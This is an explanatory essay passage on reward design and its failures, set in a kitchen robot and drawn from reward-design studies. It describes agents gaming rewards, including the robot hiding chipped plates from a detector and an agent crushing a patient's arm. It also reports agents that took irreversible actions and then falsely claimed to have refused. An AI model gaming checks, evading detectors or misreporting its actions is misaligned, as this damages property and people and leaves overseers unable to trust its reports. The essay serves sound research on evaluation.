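Adding features makes a reward harder to read. Ten more yes-or-no features would increase Devidze's LineK reward from 120 numbers to 122,880. Designers can avoid this growth by giving each feature its own weight, but then the reward can't represent interactions between features. If the extra features come from a neural network, a reader may not know what they measure.

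Each new feature also gives the agent another measurement to exploit. Suppose the kitchen designers add a chip detector that finds a share t of chipped plates and never gives a false alarm. The reward is now −2 for each chipped plate the detector finds and 1 for every other plate in the rack. Careful work earns 10 − 1.5t an hour and fast work earns 20 − 36t. Even a mediocre detector would fix the problem, because careful work earns more as long as the detector finds more than 29% of chips.

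But the robot can earn more by turning the chipped edge of each plate away from the camera. If this reduces the detection rate to 10%, fast work earns 16.4 and careful work about 9.9. The reward now accounts for chips, but the camera misses most of them, so the plates suffer the same damage as before. Similarly, when Yao and colleagues added an unreliable check for visual evidence to a reward, hacking increased at every model size.

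Richer input can also make learning harder, even without any exploitation. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train features on positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them. They reported results for one kind of input at a time, so a person had already decided what was relevant. Similarly, the Pong agent improved when researchers hid the opponent's paddle.

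This objection is a good reason to add features selectively, but not to leave out one that people know matters. A reward that ignores chips favours damage from the start, whereas one that includes a chip detector does so only if the robot learns to evade the detector. The best features to add are measurements the robot can't easily influence, such as an inspection at a time and place it can't predict.

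### Evaluating in terms the reward does not use

Designers can keep the reward unchanged and evaluate the agent with a separate measure. In simulations, they can use a hidden performance function, but a real-world evaluation needs a measurement or a person that can detect what the reward missed.

The recent paper *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, studies systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it, examines the result and revises the reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

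In one task, a simulated robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent scored well on the benchmark reward but poorly on a separate reward for human preferences. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In the walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 agents earned at least 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple programs that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot, and these earned comparable rewards.

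Asking whether behaviour looks natural doesn't name any features, so a rater can object to backwards hopping even if nobody listed it as a failure. However, the two raters agreed less on naturalness than on completion, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.83 between their scores. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors, but few people would consider backwards hopping natural.

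The videos also left things out. The raters' judgments of completion correlated at 0.78 with benchmark scores on tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 on the tasks with patients, where success depends on forces that a video doesn't show. The paper recommends giving automated judges direct access to such quantities. Some camera angles also hid the outcome from a vision-language model scoring the videos, and the researchers noticed only when they checked for themselves.

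Two limited measures can each catch failures the other misses if they have different gaps. *AgentAbstain* combines a fixed check on the actions an agent took with a language model's judgment of the agent's final message. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Their messages alone would look like proper refusals, but the record of actions shows that they acted.

A measure stops being independent once someone optimises it. Many of the systems in the 2026 comparison use the benchmark score to decide which reward to keep, so a high final score partly results from that selection. The same would happen in the kitchen if the designers trained fifty robots and kept the one with the fewest complaints, since they might pick one that chips plates without guests noticing. They would need to inspect its plates using a check they hadn't used to choose it.
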